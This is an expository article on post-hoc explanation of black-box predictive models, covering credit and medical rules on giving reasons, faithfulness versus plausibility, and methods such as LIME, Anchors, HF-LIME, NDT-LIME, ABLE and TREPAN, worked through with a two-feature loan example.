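# Post-hoc explanation of predictive models: surrogate explainers, learned explainers and their faithfulness

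## Predictive models, black boxes and what counts as an explanation

A predictive model is a function that takes in a record and returns a prediction. The record might describe a loan applicant, a patient or a prisoner who is up for parole. Each item in it, such as income, blood pressure or number of past arrests, is a feature. The prediction is usually a number, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. Developers train the model by fitting it to a large set of past records with known outcomes. Some trained models are short enough to read, but many are deep neural networks or several hundred decision trees whose outputs are added into one score, and even their developers cannot follow how a particular record led to a particular number. A model is a black box if people can query it for outputs but cannot follow its workings, either because they are too complex or because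 its owner keeps them hidden.

Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a black box's predictions after the model has been trained. Some methods fit a simple model to the complex one and interpret the simple model instead. Others train a network, or an agent that learns by trial and error, to produce the explanation. In both cases, the explanation comes from something other than the model that made the prediction, so it can be wrong about that model.

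### Why people want reasons

Since amendments in 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give rejected applicants a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described the purposes of this duty in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less room to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or have mistakes corrected. The circular also told lenders not to use algorithms too complex to yield accurate reasons, and an endnote warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must still validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

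The statute and its regulation require lenders to give reasons. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of a car counted against an applicant, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment.

European law takes a similar position. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure actually applied, in terms that a person can understand and challenge, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling people how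 far different data would have changed the result.

In medicine, the clinician reads the explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) exempts programs that meet four criteria, one of which is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The agency worries about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. It considers software for urgent decisions to fail the review criterion because clinicians don't have time for the review. It recommends supplying, among other things, a description of the underlying data and the results of validation studies, which no post-hoc method can provide.

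Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, which the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about that reasoning.

### Models a person can read, and explanations for the rest

One way to meet these demands is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses decision trees as its example. A person can read all of a small tree of yes-or-no questions, so the tree is a global explanation, which covers every prediction the model makes. A large tree may be too much to take in, but the path from its first question to one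 applicant's result is still short and is a local explanation, which covers a single prediction.

People have long disagreed about whether high-stakes decisions should be left to interpretable models. Jacovi and Goldberg caution both sides that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested. For example, researchers once took attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word, to be reasons for the model's output, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

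Most research has gone into post-hoc methods because black boxes often predict better than interpretable models, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Some of these methods work only on one class of model, while others are model-agnostic, meaning they apply to any black box (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). The best-known model-agnostic method is LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. Such a simple model is called a surrogate, and it can be local, fitted near one input, or global, fitted across all inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists "proxy" as another name for a surrogate, and "model distillation" and "student-teacher" as names for the fitting.

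### One applicant, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model uses only two features, whether an applicant's income is high and whether their debt is low. It estimates the probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is 0.6 or more. The last column below gives the make-up of the lender's past applicants.

| High income | Low debt | Model's score | Past applicants per 1,000 |
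|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 480 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 120 |
| no | yes | 0.3 | 20 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 380 |

An applicant with a high income and low debt scores 0.9 and gets the loan. Why?

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. One way to compute these scores is to remove each feature in turn. Removing the high income lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.3, so income gets 0.6. Removing the low debt instead lowers it to 0.5, so debt gets 0.4. These scores add up to 1.0, which is more than the 0.7 gap between this applicant and one with neither advantage. Starting from the applicant with neither and adding each feature separately gives 0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt, which is too little. The two features together raise the output by 0.3 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and any attribution has to split that surplus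 between them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the term completeness for the requirement that the scores sum to the full gap, here 0.7. They also warn against reading attributions causally. A real pay rise might lead the applicant to borrow more, and the 0.6 doesn't include that effect.

A rule states conditions and the outcome that follows from them, such as "if income is high and debt is low, approve." This rule holds for all 480 past applicants it covers. The shorter rule "if income is high, approve" is easier to remember but holds for only 480 of the 600 it covers, or 80%. When a rule covers a region around one record, researchers call it an anchor, and the share of covered cases for which it holds is its precision.

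A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the record, usually the closest one, that would have received a different prediction. If this applicant's debt had been high, the score would have been 0.5, and if the income had not been high, it would have been 0.3. Either score would have led to a refusal. Each version differs from the original by one feature, so there can be two equally close counterfactuals even with only two features. Counterfactuals are more useful to people who have been refused. An applicant with a high income and high debt, who scores 0.5, learns that paying down the debt would bring approval. Counterfactuals are also the form of explanation closest to what the EU court suggested.

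### Hiding a feature

The usual way to remove a feature is with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep and which to hide. For the applicant above, with income listed first, the mask (1, 0) keeps income and hides debt. Most models cannot accept a record with a missing value, so a baseline supplies a replacement for the hidden one. The attribution above used a fixed baseline, a record with "no" in both columns, which is why mask (1, 0) gives 0.5.

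Sarpong and Commey list other common choices: a record of zeros, the population average, or values drawn from the training data. The choice affects the result. If the method replaces the applicant's debt with a value drawn at random from the 1,000 past applicants, 500 of whom had low debt, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it draws only from the 600 who, like the applicant, had high incomes, 480 of whom had low debt, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. So hiding the low debt lowers the same applicant's score by 0.4, 0.2 or 0.08 under the same model. The two ways of drawing a replacement are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of each other, which income and debt rarely are.

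American credit law already contains a choice of this kind. The CFPB's commentary gives lenders two sample methods for selecting the reasons to disclose. One finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. The other does the same using the average of all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, and they may select different reasons.

Filling in values can also produce off-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in training. Mask (0, 1) produces a person with low debt and no high income, and only 20 of 1,000 past applicants fit that description. The model had few such examples to learn from, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that models are prone to error in regions that the training data covers poorly. This is a mild case. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out, or a medical note with every other word deleted,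 may resemble nothing in the training set, so the explanation rests on the model's behaviour on inputs it will never be used for. Drawing replacements only from similar people avoids most of this problem but requires estimating how all the features vary together.

The number of possible masks doubles with each feature, so thirty features allow more than a billion. A method that depends on the effects of many masks must therefore sample them or use a shortcut. One shortcut is an amortised explainer, a network trained once on many inputs so that it can explain a new one in a single pass. Another is an agent that learns where to search.

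That second approach comes from reinforcement learning. The state is the situation the agent faces, such as an applicant's record and its current score. An action is something the agent can do, such as switching debt from high to low. The reward is a number defined by the designer, perhaps 1 if the loan decision flips, minus a small penalty for each feature changed. The policy sets the probability of each action in each state. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy many times, then adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by higher rewards become more probable. It needs only the black box's outputs to compute the reward, so it suits models whose internals can't be inspected.

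### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers constantly confuse the two, which is understandable because plausibility is much easier to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a common test of how closely the words that an explanation highlights match those that human annotators marked. A high score shows that the explanation resembles human reasoning, but the model may have used something else.

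Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though each highlight is arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need one.

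A model's predictive accuracy, or how often it is right about the world, is separate from a surrogate's faithfulness to the model. Suppose that of the 20 past applicants with low debt and no high income, 14 repaid. The model's score of 0.3 for them is then much too low, since the right score would be about 0.7. A faithful surrogate still returns 0.3 for these applicants, because an explanation ought to reproduce the model's mistakes. A surrogate that returned 0.7 would predict repayment better but misdescribe the model that is refusing them.

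When an explanation is itself a model, its fidelity is its measured agreement with the black box on a stated set of inputs, and it can vary greatly with the set chosen. Suppose a surrogate starts at 0.2, adds 0.3 for a high income and adds 0.4 for low debt. It matches the lender's model exactly in three rows of the table, which cover 980 of every 1,000 past applicants, so its fidelity on those applicants is 98%. For someone with low debt alone, it returns 0.6, which is twice the model's score and enough for a loan. It also ranks low debt above high income, whereas the removal test put income first. Despite its high fidelity, the surrogate gives a wrong account of how the model works because it has no term for the interaction between the two features.

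Dasgupta and colleagues stress that faithfulness also depends on the population on which the system is used; an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. If the lender opens a branch in a town where pensioners with modest incomes and no debts make up half of the new applicants, the same surrogate agrees with the model only half the time.

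Stability is how little an explanation changes when the sampling, the input or the training run changes slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg trace its appeal to the assumption that if a model treats two similar applicants alike, its reasoning was probably similar, so their explanations should be similar too. Instability is therefore a warning sign, but stability proves much less, since a method that printed "income" for every applicant would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

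Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than its model can be faithful everywhere, since it leaves things out by design. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That question is sensible but hard to answer. Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's model line by line against the table above, but no such table exists for a large model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and so rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ from one task or model to the next.

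## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Anyone with access to a model can query it on as many invented applicants as they like, even without a full table of its scores. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds an explanation from such queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), on the premise that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near any one input.

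### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can understand, whatever form the model itself uses. The description lists the words in a text or the superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in a photograph. Each item gets a one, and changing it to a zero deletes the word or greys out the patch, so each altered version of the input corresponds to a mask of ones and zeros.

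LIME then generates several thousand masks at random, choosing first how many items to keep and then which ones. It rebuilds the text or image for each mask, queries the black box on it and records the output. Versions close to the original count for more, with weights that come from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is the altered version and D is the distance between them. The kernel width, σ, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With a small σ, only near-copies of x have much weight, while a very large σ makes all the samples count about equally.

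The last step fits a linear model, g, to the weighted samples. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, f is the black box and z′ is the mask that produced z. The first term sums the squared differences between the outputs of the surrogate and the black box, each multiplied by its weight. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for any surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for any other, which limits the explanation to K items. Checking every possible set of K items would take too long, so LIME picks the items with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then recomputes their coefficients by least squares. These coefficients are the explanation, and a positive one means that the item's presence raises the surrogate's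 output.

On a 2016 laptop, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues named two cases in which the method must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can express the reason. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful there. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing it to the user with the explanation.

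### The original tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The models were sparse, though, which suits a sparse linear surrogate. The same check is impossible on a model that needs explaining, because nobody knows which features it relies on.

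One of the tests with human participants asked online workers to compare explanations of two text classifiers and pick the better classifier. Both were trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, this classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most workers picked the second. They also did well, though less so, with a cruder method that deleted influential words until the prediction flipped, so part of their success came from seeing any explanation at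 all.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. The flaw was also one that superpixels can show, since snow occupies a patch of the picture.

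### One applicant, several sets of coefficients

The applicant with a high income and low debt has only four possible masks, so LIME can use all of them and skip the sampling. With "no" as the baseline for both features, the model's scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the four masks have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

0.125 + 0.45 × (high income) + 0.25 × (low debt)

The surrogate's R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's scores that it reproduces, is high, at about 0.92, but it gives the applicant in question a score of 0.825 where the model gives 0.9. Its scores are 0.075 too low for people with both advantages or neither, and 0.075 too high for people with one. A linear surrogate has no term for the extra 0.3 that the two features add when they occur together, so the regression puts part of it into the coefficients and leaves the rest as error.

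Suppose that each hidden feature halves a sample's weight, so the four masks weigh 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The coefficients become 0.50 for income and 0.30 for debt. If the squared distance is the number of hidden features, this weighting corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2. The table shows the results for other widths.

| Weight multiplier per hidden feature | Kernel width | Income | Debt | Surrogate's score, both advantages | Surrogate's score, neither |
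|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| ½ | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.867 | 0.067 |
| 1/10 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.898 | −0.048 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.900 | −0.100 |

The bottom row contains the same 0.6 and 0.4 that came from removing each feature in turn. A very narrow kernel ignores the mask that hides both features, so the surrogate fits the applicant and the two nearest alternatives exactly. It then gives someone with neither advantage a negative probability of repaying. Each row is the correct answer to the regression for its weights, and nothing in the black box favours one row over another. Income always comes first, but it counts for 1.8 times as much as debt at the top of the table and 1.5 times as much at the bottom. The kernel width is therefore part of the answer, and a lender that reported the coefficients alone would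 be leaving something out. (Yet another set of weights makes the regression return Shapley values, an attribution rule from game theory.)

With many features, narrow kernels also waste samples, because most random masks land far from the original and get almost no weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proves a guarantee for LIME's accuracy in which the number of samples grows with e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Cutting the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that number by more than 160,000.

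### How a relevant feature can vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. They studied the version for tabular data, which divides each feature into ranges, by default at the quartiles of the training data. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each feature of a sample falls in the same range as in the original. The proof assumes that the black box is linear and the samples are normally distributed, conditions under which a linear surrogate should do well.

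LIME partly recovers a linear model. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, features the model ignores get zero, and repeated runs agree if there are enough samples. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a function of ten features that equals ten times the first minus ten times the second. LIME gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave the first feature about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although the function depends on both equally strongly. They concluded that users should not read much into the size of a coefficient. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation and the first remained.

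The ranges cause this. For a linear black box, a feature's coefficient is the average output for samples inside the range containing the original input minus the average for samples outside it, with the other features held equal. After weighting, the samples form a bell curve centred between the population average and the original input, and a narrower kernel moves the centre towards the input. If the centre is exactly in the middle of the range, the feature has the same average value inside and outside, so its coefficient is zero however steep the model's slope. Some kernel width will produce this result whenever the middle of the range lies between the population average and the input.

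For example, a lender's score might rise linearly with income, and an applicant might earn half a standard deviation more than average, which falls in the quartile from the average to 0.67 standard deviations above it. With a kernel width of one standard deviation, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives income a coefficient of 0.13 times the true slope. At a width of 0.69 the coefficient is zero. At 0.4 it is −0.19 times the true slope, so the explanation would show the applicant's above-average income as lowering the score.

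Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width. If it is very large, the surrogate describes the whole model. If it is very small, every sample with significant weight falls in the same ranges as the original input, so the surrogate becomes a constant. They also showed that the surrogate's output at the input itself generally has an error that more sampling will not remove. These results are for a linear black box, and they expected the explanations to be worse for more complicated ones.

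Later work partly supports this. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two researchers, analysed LIME's default settings and again found that LIME ignores the features a linear model does not use. For models that divide the input space into blocks, as decision trees do, the paper found artefacts that could mislead users. This matters in lending, where the black box may well be a large collection of trees. The findings for images are more favourable. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that if the model is smooth, a superpixel's coefficient resembles the sum of its integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

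### Rules that come with their own limits

LIME doesn't indicate which other inputs its coefficients apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment model in which the word "not" raises the score of a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who sees that explanation may wrongly expect "not" to raise the score of "not good" as well. The paper proposes explaining the prediction with a rule instead, such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". The rule counts as an anchor if its precision on altered inputs is at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it.

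The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. Estimating every candidate's precision accurately would take too many queries, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play queries the black box on a new input that satisfies the rule. The play scores one if the prediction matches the original and zero otherwise. The algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on each rule's precision and queries the leading rule and its strongest rival until it can distinguish them within a set tolerance. The search carries forward the ten best rules at each length to avoid getting stuck with a bad early choice, and it returns the qualifying rule with the widest coverage.

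According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the software for text looks for the shortest rule by default, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to have wide coverage. Suppose a classifier classifies a review as positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that, for a review with all three words, an exhaustive version of the search returns "good" alone.

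In the loan example, LIME ranks income first for this applicant, but Anchors returns a rule based only on debt. The rule "if income is high, approve" has a precision of 80%, below the required 95%. The rule "if debt is low, approve" passes, because the model approves 480 of the 500 past applicants with low debt, or 96%. The search returns this rule because it covers 50% of applicants, while the rule with both conditions covers 48%.

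The anchor is precise because nearly everyone in the population with low debt also has a high income. If the method instead takes each altered record's income from any past applicant, the low-debt rule's precision falls to 60% and only the two-condition rule still qualifies as an anchor. At the new branch, where half the applicants are pensioners, the low-debt rule's precision would be 32%, assuming the other half resemble past applicants.

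Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on data about incomes, reoffending and loans. A simulated user who applied each anchor only where its conditions held predicted the black box's output correctly 93% to 99.7% of the time. One who applied each LIME explanation to every new case was right 66% to 81% of the time, but this test puts LIME at a disadvantage because its explanations are meant for nearby cases. When the LIME user skipped enough doubtful cases to match the anchors' precision, neither method consistently covered more cases.

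They also ran a study with 26 students, who could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of the income model, students with an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, against 68.3% with LIME, but they made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, against 89.2% with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly more accurate, at 89.9% to 87.4%. On the reoffending data, both methods reached about 98%. In one image question-answering task, students with LIME did worse (57.5%) than students with no explanation (61.5%), while those with anchors reached 93.0%. The main benefit of anchors seems to have been that students knew when not to make a prediction.

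Some inputs have no useful anchor. For one person whom the income model placed just over the threshold, with a probability of 0.57, the anchor included nine of the twelve features. It showed little more than that the case was borderline, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be preferable in such cases. Other rule-based methods can also do better than Anchors on ordinary cases. *ReasonX* (2026), which extracts rules from a decision tree fitted to the black box, reports that anchors were shorter on average than its own rules but less precise and narrower in coverage. Anchors also took roughly ten to a hundred times as long to compute, because the method runs a new search with new queries for every input.

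Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before. If the black box may be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 100% is not informative. A 96% rule allows exceptions, and in a deep enough tree these could fall on whichever applicants the user asks about. The anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly 100%, or if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for gradients, and they regard LIME as a variant of gradient explanations. Their definition is demanding because it concerns what a user can exclude with certainty. A 96% rule is still likely to hold for an applicant drawn at random from the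 same population, but it is much weaker support for a particular applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

### Surrogates that bend

Most attempts to improve LIME have kept its linear form. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants, nine of which use some kind of linear surrogate and change the sampling, the weighting or how the coefficients are estimated. Other researchers have used nonlinear surrogates instead.

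*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which uses a spline made of hinges. A hinge is zero up to some value of a feature and then rises in a straight line, so a sum of hinges can bend wherever the black box does. Products of hinges can represent interactions. HF-LIME also draws its samples from a ball around the input, with more points at the distances the kernel weights more heavily, so it doesn't need to generate distant points and then give them tiny weights. Shrestha and colleagues object to LIME's default kernel width, three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. This width exceeds 1 for any model with two or more features, and they say it "cannot be regarded as truly local".

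The experiments covered three kinds of black box on five datasets at six kernel widths, and measured the typical gap between surrogate and black box (the root mean square error). On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was itself 47% lower than LIME's, so sampling from the ball accounts for more of the improvement than the spline. For a random forest on diabetes data at the narrowest width, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. But for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON had the lowest error, at 0.228, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME, which is close to the full range of a probability. The test points came from the ball that LEMON and HF-LIME also use for training,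 which puts LIME at some disadvantage.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's method, NDT-LIME, uses a neural decision tree as the surrogate. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted samples, then converts it into a small neural network with the same structure. Each yes-or-no split becomes gradual, and further training adjusts all the splits together to bring the surrogate closer to the black box. They compared NDT-LIME with two versions of LIME, one using a linear surrogate and the other an ordinary tree, on eight datasets with a neural network as the black box. The scores below are R-squared for fidelity and, for stability, the average similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs, where 1 is the maximum.

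| Dataset | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets and better than the linear surrogate on all but Ames Housing. GLIME, which also uses a linear surrogate but samples better, beat the neural tree on two datasets, scoring 0.913 on Ames Housing. As with HF-LIME, some of the poor fit that seems to come from using a linear surrogate is due to sampling in the wrong place.

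On Digits, the neural tree's explanations also varied noticeably from run to run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variety can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That might help a developer who generates many explanations and compares them, but a rejected applicant receives only one.

### Sampling at the decision boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a simple surrogate but changes the data it learns from. If an applicant is far from the line between approval and refusal, almost every nearby sample gets the same decision. A surrogate can then match the decision for every sample while putting the line in the wrong place.

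ABLE creates 150 neighbours by adding a little random noise to the input. For each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction. It then runs a second attack from the flipped point to get back to the original prediction. The two attacks produce a pair of points that lie close together on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, to the 300 points and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

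Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, which differ in the attack they use, on 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. The best version had an average R-squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. For one network that predicts forest types, the figures were 0.972 and 0.026. LIME scored higher on one of the income models, with 0.946 against at most 0.874 for ABLE. They also added slight noise to each input and compared the five most important features before and after. The average overlap was 0.932 for ABLE's most stable version and 0.878 for LIME.

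Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, so the R-squared values refer to different inputs and aren't directly comparable. Three of the four versions also need the model's gradients, which an outsider with only query access can't get. The fourth needs only queries and averaged an R-squared of 0.831, still well above LIME, but it took about two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

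ABLE's coefficients also differ in meaning from LIME's. LIME's describe what moves the score near the applicant, while ABLE's describe what separates approval from refusal at the nearest stretch of boundary. In the loan example, losing either the income advantage or the debt advantage turns approval into refusal. A surrogate trained on equal numbers of each kind of flip would therefore give income and debt the same coefficient, even though income has the larger effect on the score. This may suit an applicant who wants to know how to keep the loan, but it would mislead someone checking how the model weighs income.

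### When the better fit is harder to read

A perfect surrogate for the loan model exists:

0.2 + 0.3 × (high income) + 0.1 × (low debt) + 0.3 × (both)

It reproduces all four scores, but it uses four numbers for four rows, so it is no shorter than the table. It also shows that the contribution of income depends on debt, at 0.3 for someone with high debt and 0.6 for someone with low debt. This is more accurate than LIME's single figure of 0.45, and people can still follow it when there are two features. With thirty features, there are 435 pairs that might interact, as well as groups of three.

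To deal with this, HF-LIME condenses the spline into one score per feature by aggregating the coefficients of the hinges that involve that feature. This can lose the bends that made the spline accurate. Suppose an applicant's score rises by 0.02 for each extra €1,000 of income between €30,000 and €60,000 and is flat elsewhere. The spline needs one hinge at €30,000 with a coefficient of 0.02 and another at €60,000 with a coefficient of −0.02. If the aggregation is a plain sum, income gets a feature score of zero, although it can raise the applicant's score by 0.6. Shrestha and colleagues report error rates for the full spline, but they did not measure how well the condensed scores shown to the user describe the black box.

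Shrestha and colleagues state that the spline is about as interpretable as a linear regression. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos state that a person can still trace an input's path through a neural tree despite the gradual splits. Neither team tested its claim with people. In an ordinary tree, the path fully determines the output. In a neural tree with the sharpness setting that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos start from, a feature value half a unit past its threshold gives 0.46 on a scale from −1 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes). Several branches then contribute to the result, so a loan officer who read out only the most likely path would describe only part of the surrogate's calculation.

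## Replacing a whole model with a tree or a set of rules

A regulator who wants to know how a lender treats all its applicants would need thousands of LIME explanations or a single global surrogate. To build a global surrogate, a developer labels a set of records with the black box's predictions instead of their real outcomes, then trains a decision tree or a set of rules on those labels.

Global fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box agree. Suppose the lender's model approves only people with both low debt and a high income, and the lender wants a surrogate tree with only one question. A tree that approves everyone with low debt agrees with the model on 980 of the 1,000 past applicants, while a tree that approves everyone with a high income agrees on 880. The search therefore selects the debt tree, which has a fidelity of 98% even though it does not use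 income.

### Getting more data from the black box

Each question in a tree divides the records, so the questions near the bottom depend on very few examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree from a trained neural network. To make up for the shortage of examples, TREPAN generates artificial records, as LIME later did.

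TREPAN always works next on the node (a point in the tree where a question could go) with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on a tenth of them scores 0.04, so it is split before a node that receives 5% and disagrees on half, which scores 0.025. TREPAN then generates artificial records that satisfy every condition on the path to the node, until the node has at least 1,000 records, real and artificial combined. It queries the network on the artificial ones and chooses the question that best separates the predictions. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?". In Craven and Shavlik's tests, TREPAN stopped splitting a node once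 at least 95% of the inputs there got the same prediction, with 95% confidence, and each tree was limited to 15 questions.

Across four datasets, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They also predicted real outcomes better than trees trained directly on those outcomes. On heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and the directly trained tree 71.0%.

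That last result doesn't hold for every surrogate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its R-squared on the actual costs was 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear regression trained directly on those costs. TREPAN's advantage probably came from the extra samples, since the heart data covered only 303 patients and a tree needs more data than a linear regression.

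TREPAN generates each feature's value separately, from that feature's own distribution, so its records don't reflect how features vary together. At the node for applicants with low debt, 40% of the generated applicants would lack a high income, compared with 4% of the real ones. The mismatch helps in this case, because only 60% of the generated applicants at that node are approved, so TREPAN adds a question about income and recovers the model's rule exactly. With realistic records, 96% would be approved, which is over TREPAN's threshold, and it would eventually stop with the one-question tree. With hundreds of features, though, TREPAN may use up its 15 questions on combinations that no real applicant has.

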